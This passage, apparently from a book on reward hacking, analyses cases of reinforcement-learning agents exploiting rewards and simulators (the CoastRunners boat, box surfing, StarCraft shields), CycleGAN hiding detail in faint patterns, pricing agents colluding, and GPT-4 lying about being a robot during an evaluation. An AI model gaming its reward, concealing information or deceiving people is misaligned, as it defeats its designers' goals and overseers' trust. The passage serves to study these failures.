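Learners that value future rewards highly can still face competing equilibria. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses a repeated game in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise, can also be an equilibrium.

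Suppose each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting once against Pavlov gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so Pavlov is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Patient players can sustain cooperation, but mutual defection is also stable for them.

Benford and Lehre developed a method for proving when an evolutionary algorithm with competing populations will reliably keep an equilibrium once it has found one. In rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to play all three at random, keeping it would stop the cycling. In the stag hunt, the algorithm also has to find the right equilibrium, because hunting hare is an equilibrium too, but a worse one than hunting stag.

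### Searching without the goal

One way to get a single learner off a peak is to stop rewarding it for approaching the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that an objective can misdirect a search, a problem they called deception. They tested this on a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze with a dead end close to the goal.

A search that rewards closeness to the goal tends to select robots that drive into the dead end. Suppose the dead end is 10 centimetres from the goal and the real route first leads 80 centimetres away. A robot that has covered half the real route scores worse than one that has driven into the dead end, so the search discards it. Better steering does not help if the robot uses it to reach the dead end more reliably.

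Novelty search instead rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots have not. It uses the goal only to decide when to stop. A common measure of novelty is the average distance from the robot's final position to the k nearest positions on record:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

The first robot to enter the dead end scores well. After several more have done so, another visit scores almost nothing because the nearest recorded positions are almost no distance away. A robot that finds a new corridor scores well even if the corridor leads away from the goal, but the score for reaching it also soon drops as more robots arrive.

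In the harder mazes, the search that rewarded closeness almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search did significantly better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and concluded that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective".

However, the maze suits novelty search particularly well. Its walls limit where a robot can end up, and two coordinates describe the final position, so a search that keeps trying new places will eventually reach the goal. Without the walls, robots could keep scoring as novel indefinitely by driving further into empty space. The designer also has to decide what counts as different behaviour, and choosing the final position already uses a good deal of knowledge about what matters in a maze.

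### When the agent watches television

A reward for novelty is a proxy too, and agents can hack it. Many reinforcement-learning agents receive a curiosity bonus on top of their ordinary reward. In one version, the bonus is larger when the agent is worse at predicting what it will see next, since bad predictions usually mean unfamiliar surroundings.

This fails if the agent finds a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never runs out, and the agent may stay and watch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In the crossroads example, the goal was worth about 60.5 at a discount of 0.99. With a bonus of 1 per step, watching forever is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99, which is more than the goal. The same is true of any bonus above about 0.61 per step.

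The television is an artificial test, but a similar problem arose in 2023 when the programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. He rewarded the agent for reaching screens that looked different from those it had seen before. It lingered near animated water and flowers because the animation kept producing new screens without any need to explore.

Both cases are reward hacking, because the agent scores well on the bonus and a better search would not make it leave. The bonus has to change. One alternative is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it cannot do with random static. In Pokémon, a designer could reward new map positions instead of new screens, which would remove the incentive to watch the water. But the agent would then get no bonus for winning a battle or picking up an item in a place it had already visited.

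## Deep reinforcement learning and the catalogues of cases, 2016 to 2026

The Pokémon agent that watched the flowers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers chooses the actions, often directly from the pixels on a screen. By 2017 one such method had beaten human scores on more than 40 of 57 Atari games. Games suit this research because they take little computing power to run and already have a score. Irpan explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that the goal in every Atari game is to maximise the score, so researchers don't have to worry about defining a reward. In one boat-racing game, however, the score did not match the intended goal.

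### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an experiment in which the company's researchers used the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as the reward. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

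The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It steered in a large circle and timed its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but on average it still scored about 20% more than human players.

OpenAI reports that the agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. This is stronger evidence of a hack than beating human players, because a better racer might have beaten them too. The agent did well on the reward as written, so a better search would at most have found a higher-scoring loop.

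Dharna and colleagues argue that the layout of the game mattered as much as the reward, and that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged differently or the course had lacked a lagoon. As an invented example, suppose a game lasts two minutes, each target is worth 100 points, and a boat that races the whole course hits 60 targets and scores 6,000. A boat that circles the lagoon every five seconds completes 24 circles, hits 72 targets and scores 7,200. If the targets took eight seconds to reappear, it could complete only 15 useful circles, for 4,500 points, and racing would be the better policy. The reward per target is the same in both versions, so nobody could predict the behaviour from the reward formula alone.

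Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward for the real goal of finishing the race. With a reward for finishing, plus a potential that rose with distance along the course, the agent would have gained nothing by circling. But the targets came with the game; OpenAI hadn't added them to help an agent learn. The game's designers could assume players already wanted to win the race.

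Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer the usual goal of such games. They saw a risk in the last idea, because an agent that had learned from many games that driving off the road carries little penalty might assume the same where doing so has serious consequences.

### From anecdotes to a research problem

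Six months before the blog post, Amodei and colleagues had answered an obvious objection to taking such stories seriously. Perhaps each hack is just one designer's mistake, and the remedy is to write a better reward next time. They replied that hacks have general causes, which make a good reward difficult to write even for a careful designer. Besides Goodhart's law, they listed five:

- The agent may observe its goal only through imperfect sensors, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.
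- Complicated systems have more bugs, and so more loopholes. For example, a player can run arbitrary computer code from inside Super Mario.
- A reward for something abstract may need a neural network to recognise it, and such networks can give absurdly high values to odd inputs.
- A measure can feed on itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks and become more popular still.
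- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom could tamper with it.

Because the causes are general, researchers can test general remedies. One proposal was to cap the reward. In the invented boat race, a cap on the reward at each step would change nothing, because the circling boat never earns more than 100 points in one step. A cap of 6,000 on the total would make racing and circling equally rewarding, so the reward would still not favour finishing.

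Amodei and colleagues also proposed combining several measures, for instance by taking the lowest. If the agent received the smaller of its score and a mark for distance completed, circling would earn very little. They warned that some behaviour might still exploit all the measures at once. They also suggested "trip wires", loopholes that the designer deliberately leaves open and monitors to detect agents that exploit them.

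They conceded that designers of simple systems could often correct hacks as they appeared, without much harm. They were concerned about more capable agents and more complicated rewards, and noted that most work on the problem so far had been theoretical.

### A brick on its side

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used a reward with several parts to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Rewarding the agent only for the finished stack taught it nothing, because random movements almost never produce one.

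The researchers therefore also rewarded the earlier stages of the task. In one version, the agent received 0.125 at each step when its fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. They reasoned that a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

During design, one version of these rewards used the height of the wrong point on the brick, which Irpan says was on the bottom face. The agent learned to raise that face by tipping the brick over instead of picking it up.

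People usually class flipping the brick as reward hacking, which is right if the task is only to lift it. For the full stacking task, that label seems wrong, because flipping earns at most 37.5 per attempt, at 0.25 per step, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. If the faulty version already gave a reward of 1 for stacking, the agent was exploiting an error in one part of the reward but was stuck at a local optimum of the total reward, and a better search would have found that stacking earned more.

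Popov and colleagues also saw agents that grasped the brick properly but then wouldn't stack it, because they would lose the grasping reward before they got the stacking reward. Suppose 50 steps remain, lowering the brick takes ten steps with no reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Holding on earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, while stacking successfully earns 40, so trying to stack is worth less than holding on unless the chance of success exceeds about 31%. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore loses reward by practising the move it most needs to learn. It is at a local optimum, although the reward is measured correctly.

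Additional rewards that rose smoothly as the arm approached each stage made the full task learnable. It worked even better to start each attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so that the agent often began close to success. The agent then needed a reward only for a finished stack, and every training run succeeded within a million steps, which is less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires a person or program to have solved the task already.

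### Fireballs that went out

An agent's reward can also be sensible while the simulated world it trains in is faulty. In 2018, in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive in a version of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into a short code, and another learned to predict the next code. Together they formed a simulator of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then used neuroevolution to train a small controller entirely inside this simulator.

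The controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to make it disappear. Fireballs in the real game don't behave like this. The simulator had learned from a limited sample of play, so its predictions were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and the controller learned to reach those situations. The controller could also read the simulator's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, and this made errors easier to find.

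The agent's policy was a hack, because it scored well in the simulator and a better search would have found more of the simulator's errors. Rewriting the reward would not help, since it already rewarded survival, which was what Ha and Schmidhuber wanted. The same policy would have scored badly in the real game, so the diagnosis depends on which environment produced the score. Testing the controller in the real game is enough to expose the hack.

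### Who decided to camp in NetHack?

The organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), complicates the view that the agents that stayed on the game's early levels were another simple case of chasing points.

The competition ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score and then by mean score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median decided the order. A few very high scores barely change a median. For example, a program that scores 30,000 in one game out of 20 and 1,000 in the others has a mean of 2,450 but a median of 1,000. A cautious program that always scores 2,000 would rank higher despite its lower mean. Teams also had to play many kinds of character, some of them weak, so they had good reason to protect the weak ones.

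Hambro and colleagues describe the "intentional restriction" of some agents to the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Other entries appear to have quit once they passed a certain score. The three best entries overall were programs written by hand, with no neural network. The best entry in the neural category, by a team called RAPH, showed signs of being restricted to the first level, but it had learned only how to fight, and its designers had written the rules for exploring the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp, but people probably made that choice in at least some of these entries.

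Camping was also not the best way to earn points. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while a player who wins the game gets at least 12,200 and the average winning human game scores 6.98 million. Camping was therefore not a hack of the game's score, and a much better search would have led away from the early levels.

However, no team had a program that could survive for long deeper in the dungeon, and camping was a sensible response to a ranking by median for a weak player. If anyone gamed a measure, it was mainly the teams. But many of the camping characters starved, because characters that don't explore run out of food. Hambro and colleagues recommended that future contests use a ranking that better reflects progress through the game, perhaps by giving credit for intermediate achievements.

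### The cheetah and a good reward

HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that pushed itself along on its back, has two legs and can move only forwards or backwards. Its reward is its speed, and the designer wants it to run fast, so the reward isn't obviously at fault.

Irpan guesses at how the behaviour arose. While moving at random, the agent found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so it learned to fall forward every time. It then learned to turn the fall into a backflip with one strong push, which earned a little more. Once it reliably landed on its back, learning to move while lying down was probably easier than learning to get up and run. Each step was an improvement on the last, but the sequence led the agent away from running.

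Irpan saw something similar with a simulated arm meant to reach for a target. Its initial random settings produced very strong forces, and it learned to spin at high speed. To do anything else, it would first have had to slow down, which takes several well-chosen actions in a row.

His essay treats these cases separately from badly designed rewards and blames them on the balance between exploration and exploitation, which can go wrong even when the reward is good. An agent learns from data that its own policy generates, so it gets mostly useless data if it explores too much and never finds anything better if it settles too early on what already works.

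Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Sumeet Batra and others looked for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The usual version of the task ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, but Batra's team removed this rule. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with its feet almost never touching the ground, but it fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. Because the search was for variety, this counted as a discovery rather than a sign that the agent was stuck.

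Repeated training runs can help show whether an agent is stuck. Three of Irpan's ten runs on a simple pendulum-balancing task failed, even though only the random starting conditions differed. He also cites a HalfCheetah experiment with a sparser reward, in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost nothing. If some runs find the intended behaviour and get a higher return from it, the others were stuck. But agreement among all the runs doesn't prove that they have found the best policy, since all ten of Jueng's agents walked into the pit even though the goal was worth more.

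Two years after Irpan, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, and pointed to newer methods that were better at escaping poor local optima. Such methods might help the cheetah, but they would not get the boat out of the lagoon, because it scored more by staying there than it could by finishing the race.

### What the catalogues include

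Many of these stories first spread by word of mouth. Irpan retells one about a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm knocked the table over, and the target landed next to the arm. In another story, a simulated hand was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it in with its own limbs. After the designer added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan warns that these accounts are second-hand and that he hasn't seen videos of them.

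In 2018, Joel Lehman, who co-invented novelty search, and many colleagues published a collection of such stories from researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation. That April, Victoria Krakovna started a public list that merged several earlier ones, including Irpan's. It began with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more through a form. By April 2020 it had about 60.

Krakovna's rule that entries must be clear hacks, not just suboptimal solutions, admits the boat and excludes the cheetah. The flipped brick is borderline, because whether it counts as a hack depends on whether we judge it by the lifting reward or the whole task. To apply the rule strictly, a curator would need to know the full reward and how much the intended behaviour would have earned, which short anecdotes often leave out.

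A hack can also be hard to tell from a good idea. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was an unconventional move that helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Both solutions surprised people, and Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate hacks from good ideas.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, is a sequel to Lehman's collection with broader inclusion criteria. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour that arose while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would misbehave. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and come from the scientists involved. The others come from publications and interviews, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes asked the original researchers for more detail.

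An account only had to be surprising to be included in the collection, so not all 26 describe hacks. The collection opens with successes in Go, poker and the board game Diplomacy. The chapter on reward hacking contains twelve accounts, including those of a robot claw that only seemed to grasp an object and hide-and-seek players that surfed on boxes.

One of the twelve doesn't involve reinforcement learning. A program called CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs, and its training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph. A map leaves out most of the detail, so the program should not have been able to do this well. It succeeded by hiding the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, it could restore the black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked plain grey. A better search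 would only have found better ways to hide the detail.

### Stories that changed on checking

People make mistakes even when they retell well-known cases. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's agent played a web game through the company's Universe software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, labels the case "post-deployment", although the boat was a research experiment. These errors don't affect the diagnosis, but the mistake about NetHack does, because people seem to have made the choices attributed to learning agents.

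The story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, changed even more. In early press reports, OpenAI's language model seemed to have decided by itself to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, and to have lied to get him to do it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran the test to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help.

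Dharna and colleagues explain that a fuller report later showed how much help the model had received. The researchers suggested hiring a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and supplied the account. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links and typed in the text. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot, it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and claimed to have poor eyesight. The Center concluded that the model was not capable of fully autonomous replication.

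The episode shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone in pursuit of a task. It is not evidence about reward hacking, because the model was not learning from a reward during the test. For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask whether the model scored well or whether a better search would have changed its behaviour.

### Sixty cases out of how many?

The catalogues show that hacks happen and take many forms. Krakovna found a long list useful in conversation, because people who hear about one hack tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. After 50 examples, they find it harder to believe that someone would have spotted every loophole in advance.

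A list can't show how often hacks happen, because it doesn't count the projects in which nothing went wrong. Sixty cases could come from 600 projects or from 600,000. The growth of Krakovna's list from 30 to about 60 in two years doesn't show that hacks became more common, since more people had heard of the list and could send in old examples. Combining sources can also count the same experiment more than once. The boat, for example, appears in OpenAI's blog post, Irpan's essay, the AI Incident Database and *AI Finds A Way*.

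Entertaining cases are also more likely to be listed. Irpan was at first annoyed by the attention given to the boat, because he thought its lesson was "blindingly obvious", but he still used it in his own essay because he knew of no more compelling video of a badly specified reward. An agent that stands still for a million steps makes a poor video, and few people would submit it to a catalogue. Krakovna's rule also excludes agents that are merely stuck, so her list can't be used to test Irpan's claim that poor local optima are much more common than hacks.

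To estimate how often reward hacking occurs, researchers have to choose the tasks before they see the results and then report every run. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* comes closer to this than any catalogue. But all its rewards were deliberately faulty, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary reward goes wrong.

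## Teams and opponents that exploit the game, 2017 to 2021

The other boats in CoastRunners did not learn, so circling the lagoon earned as much reward at the end of training as when the agent first discovered it. When the other players also learn, a strategy's value changes over time. A footballer who always aims penalties at the left corner scores until goalkeepers start diving that way, and then the right corner is better.

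Most training methods improve each agent as if the others would stay the same. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 exception called LOLA, in which each agent accounted for how its moves would change what its opponent learned next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that trained independently kept defecting. The LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and defects only after the other player has defected.

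Other learners also affect how long an exploit lasts. An opponent that loses to it may learn a counter, which a scripted opponent can't do. If several learners benefit from the same exploit, none of them has an incentive to stop using it, even if the designer dislikes the result.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. At each later step, the hiders got 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite.

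In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor was infinite. The hiders used their head start to grab an object, then ran backwards away from the seekers while holding it up as a shield. They won every time. The hiders really were hidden, so the reward was correct, and a better search for strategies would not have made them stop. The seekers had no counter either, so the researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The penalty has to apply at every step to work, because a hider can earn up to 144 in a game and would still gain by running away if it were penalised only once.

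At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

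Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. It worked because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box underneath it moved the box too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing themselves forwards pushes the crate backwards equally hard.

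The hiders learned to counter this exploit by locking all the boxes before building their fort, so nobody needed to patch it. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this happened after 458 million games. The defence was incomplete, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

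The hiders also found a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside, which would discourage this trick.

Whether box surfing counts as reward hacking depends on what the researchers wanted. It helped the seekers find hiders, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was exciting. But it relied on a fault in the simulation, which weakens it as a demonstration of tool use in a realistic physical world. A team that stopped training after 110 million games would not have seen box surfing, so finding no exploits during training is weak evidence that none exist.

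### When the contest stops early

The full sequence appeared only when the arena varied enough from game to game. With one hider, one seeker and no interior walls, it stopped after two stages, with the hiders running away and using boxes as movable shields. This result alone does not show whether the seekers had no good reply in such an open arena or just never found one.

A variant with food raises the same problem. The hiders earned extra reward for eating food, which they could do only while they were all hidden. Each time they ate a piece, another appeared somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. They were stuck in a worse strategy if eight boxes were enough to enclose the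 larger square, but otherwise the small fort may have been the best they could do.

In another variant, the seekers earned reward by collecting food and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, then walled them in with boxes. A penalty throughout the game for going near the outer walls did not prevent this. The hiders learned to stay back and push the seekers with a long box, but this took about four times as much training as trapping the seekers without the penalty. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

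### Shields that grew back

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set up small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controlled each soldier or vehicle on one side and saw only what was near it, while the game's built-in AI controlled the other side with fixed rules. The goal was to win as many battles as possible. Wins are rare early in training, so the default reward also gave the whole team points for damaging and killing enemies.

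Some enemy units have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned not to kill these units when they could, but to wait for the shields to recover and then shoot the shields down again. An opponent that could learn might have attacked during the pause, but the built-in AI could not adapt.

Some invented numbers show when this pays. Suppose a shield takes 20 steps to recover, shooting it down again earns 50, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the researchers' own experiments. Leaving aside the time limit on battles, repeating this forever is worth

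50 × 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 225.

If killing the last enemy and winning the battle give a total reward of 200, the team earns more by waiting. If the total is 300, it would earn more by finishing the battle, so a team that keeps waiting is stuck in a worse strategy.

Potential-based shaping would remove the gain by subtracting reward for every point the shields regained. Dharna and colleagues write that the developers patched the exploit, but some of the incentive may have remained. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter imitation of the benchmark, notes that the original's returns should lie between 0 and 20 but can go higher because health and shields regenerate.

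### Letting the game fight the battle

The other StarCraft exploit arose without any reward for damage. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in early experiments and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", where StarCraft's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary rules to prevent this. The published benchmark also switches off the units' automatic responses to attack, so a unit fights back only if its agent issues the command.

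This behaviour may have been a local optimum, although Foerster describes it as maximising the reward. In one of the easier battles, both sides have the same eight units. If the built-in AI fights equally well for either side, handing over control wins about half the time, which averages 0 when a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. Samvelyan and colleagues later trained agents that won more than 95% of these battles themselves, which would average at least 0.9 under the same scheme. This suggests that a better search could have led the first agents back to the battlefield, but it doesn't show that they could have learned this from wins and losses alone, because the later agents were trained with the damage-based reward.

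### A level generator that favoured one player

Agents can also exploit a training scheme by working together. Dennis and colleagues introduced one such scheme, PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Its purpose is to give a learner, called the protagonist, a steady supply of useful practice levels. A generator that earned reward whenever the protagonist failed would simply make impossible levels. PAIRED therefore adds another player, the antagonist, and rewards the generator for the gap between them:

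estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

The generator and the antagonist are trained to widen the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, and the protagonist is trained to close it. On an impossible level both players score 0, so the generator's reward is 0. If the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 30, the generator's reward is 50, and the protagonist has a level that it could learn to solve.

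This works only if both players face the same conditions. Dharna and colleagues report that Dennis's team also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the generator could change a joint's resistance while the robot was moving. The generator seemed to detect which player was controlling the robot. It applied much stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easy for the antagonist, and training failed. If the antagonist scored 90 and the protagonist 5, for example, the gap would be 85, but it would not show what the protagonist still needed to learn.

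The researchers never fully established how the generator told the players apart. The players may have moved differently enough for the generator to identify them from the robot's position. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the generator recognised, but nobody has confirmed this. A generator that had to choose all its forces before either player started could not have treated them differently in this way.

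PAIRED can also get stuck. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that the generator can't keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving or reaches a local optimum. If the antagonist never scores more than 40 on any level, the gap between their scores disappears once the protagonist can match that score, even if a score of 100 is possible.

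### Sellers that keep prices high

The favoured antagonist and the generator gained at the expense of the designer's goal. Pricing programs can also gain together, but each one does what its owner wants, and customers pay higher prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two competing sellers, both Q-learning agents rewarded with their own profit. At every step, each chose a price after seeing the previous step's prices. They had no other way to communicate.

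The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The simulated sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level. The measure of their success is how far their average profit rises from competitive profit, scored as 0, toward monopoly profit, scored as 1. Competitive profit is what a seller earns at the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what it would earn if one owner set both prices. If these are 20 and 40 and the sellers average 35, the measure is 0.75.

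To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single step. The other seller cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This resembles the way a cartel punishes cheating. Both learners earn more under this arrangement than they would by competing, unlike in the mediocre stable states of self-play.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes that punishment sustains the collusion. In a replication, undercutting for one step was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But if one seller's strategy stayed fixed, the other could raise its profit by 17.5% on average with the best possible departure from the high prices. Many of these pairs were therefore probably not at an equilibrium. The high prices lasted because neither seller had tried the profitable departure.

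The cooperation also depended on the partner, falling by 80% when sellers from separate runs played each other with their strategies frozen. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which prices became competitive once the programs faced opponents they had not trained with.

The sellers may also learn too slowly for the result to carry over to real markets. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the time they need at about a million steps, or 114 years if prices changed once an hour. Learning is slow partly because Q-learning agents begin by trying prices at random, and a rival that prices at random does not punish undercutting. More advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in some runs, and in those runs each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the weakness found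 in the Q-learning pairs does not apply to every algorithm.

Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for simple programs that estimate demand from a faulty model and then choose the price that seems most profitable. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work in which sellers reach high prices because they all rely on the same AI model.

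*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Another study found price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. These findings from real markets are good grounds for concern about the software, but they don't show that it learned to punish undercutting. The distinction could matter in court because competition law generally requires an agreement, and two programs may raise prices without anyone making one.

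### League training

The sellers whose high prices fell when they met unfamiliar sellers had each trained with only one partner. Plain self-play can similarly produce agents that do poorly against unfamiliar opponents. DeepMind reduced this risk for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar (2019) by training it in a league of agents.

DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of the agents to use as opponents. The main agents, meant to become strong all-round players, trained against their current selves and these frozen copies. They played more often against opponents that beat them than against those they could already beat.

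For example, suppose the chance of meeting an old opponent is proportional to the square of the agent's loss rate against it. If the agent loses 10%, 50% and 80% of its games against three old opponents, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays about 71% of these games against the third opponent and only about 1% against the first. If it starts to forget how to beat an old opponent, it plays that opponent more often, which helps prevent rock-paper-scissors cycles.

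Training against old opponents doesn't fix a weakness that none of them found, so DeepMind also trained exploiter agents. Some played against the main agents and only had to find a way to beat them, even if the same trick would fail against everyone else. Others looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them too. DeepMind sometimes reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, which encouraged them to find new attacks.

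Exploiters also work against the narrowing that Pollack and Blair described, because an exploiter gains by steering the game into positions where its opponent is weak. Quanta Magazine reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players by October 2019, although this does not show how much of AlphaStar's strength came from the league.

A league changes the opponents but not the game, so it would not have stopped the hiders from running away across an endless floor, a strategy no seeker could counter. An exploiter also cannot end a run of draws unless one player can win by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

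## Monopoly players that mortgaged everything, 2022

The neural networks in one Monopoly experiment went through a phase in which they mortgaged all their property and every game ended in a draw. It is unclear whether one network could have done better by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. The experiment became known through *AI learns insane Monopoly strategies*, a video by the YouTube creator b2studios that Boing Boing featured in March 2022.

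The written accounts of the experiment are second-hand. Hamman's marketing newsletter piece, *What happened when an AI played 11 million games of Monopoly?*, and an unsigned 2025 blog post, *AI Learns To Play Monopoly*, agree on the main events. b2studios also published the code as MonopolyNEAT. But neither account explains how the networks were scored, how much a draw was worth or when the program stopped an unfinished game, and the diagnosis depends partly on all three.

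### Bots that refused to trade

Monopoly players roll two dice to move round a board of 40 squares, 28 of which they can buy. Anyone who lands on another player's property pays rent. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses and hotels on them, which raise the rent steeply. Players collect $200 from the bank for each lap. The last player who has not gone bankrupt wins.

b2studios started with simple programmed players that bought everything, never traded, built houses when they could and mortgaged property only when desperate. In a test of a million games, 70% of four-player games ended in stalemate, compared with 42% for three players and 4% for two.

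A rough calculation suggests these figures are plausible. If the properties are divided randomly among four players, the chance that a single player holds a whole colour group is 1/4 for a group of two and 1/16 for a group of three. The board has two groups of two and six groups of three, so nobody completes a group in (3/4)² × (15/16)⁶, or about 38%, of games. The corresponding figures are 22% for three players and 4% for two. A complete group does not always bankrupt the other players, so the real stalemate rates should be somewhat higher, as they are for three and four players.

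Winners owned the expensive dark blue group most often, but the cheap brown group came second. This is partly because both groups have only two properties, which makes them easier to complete by luck.

### Two weeks of evolution

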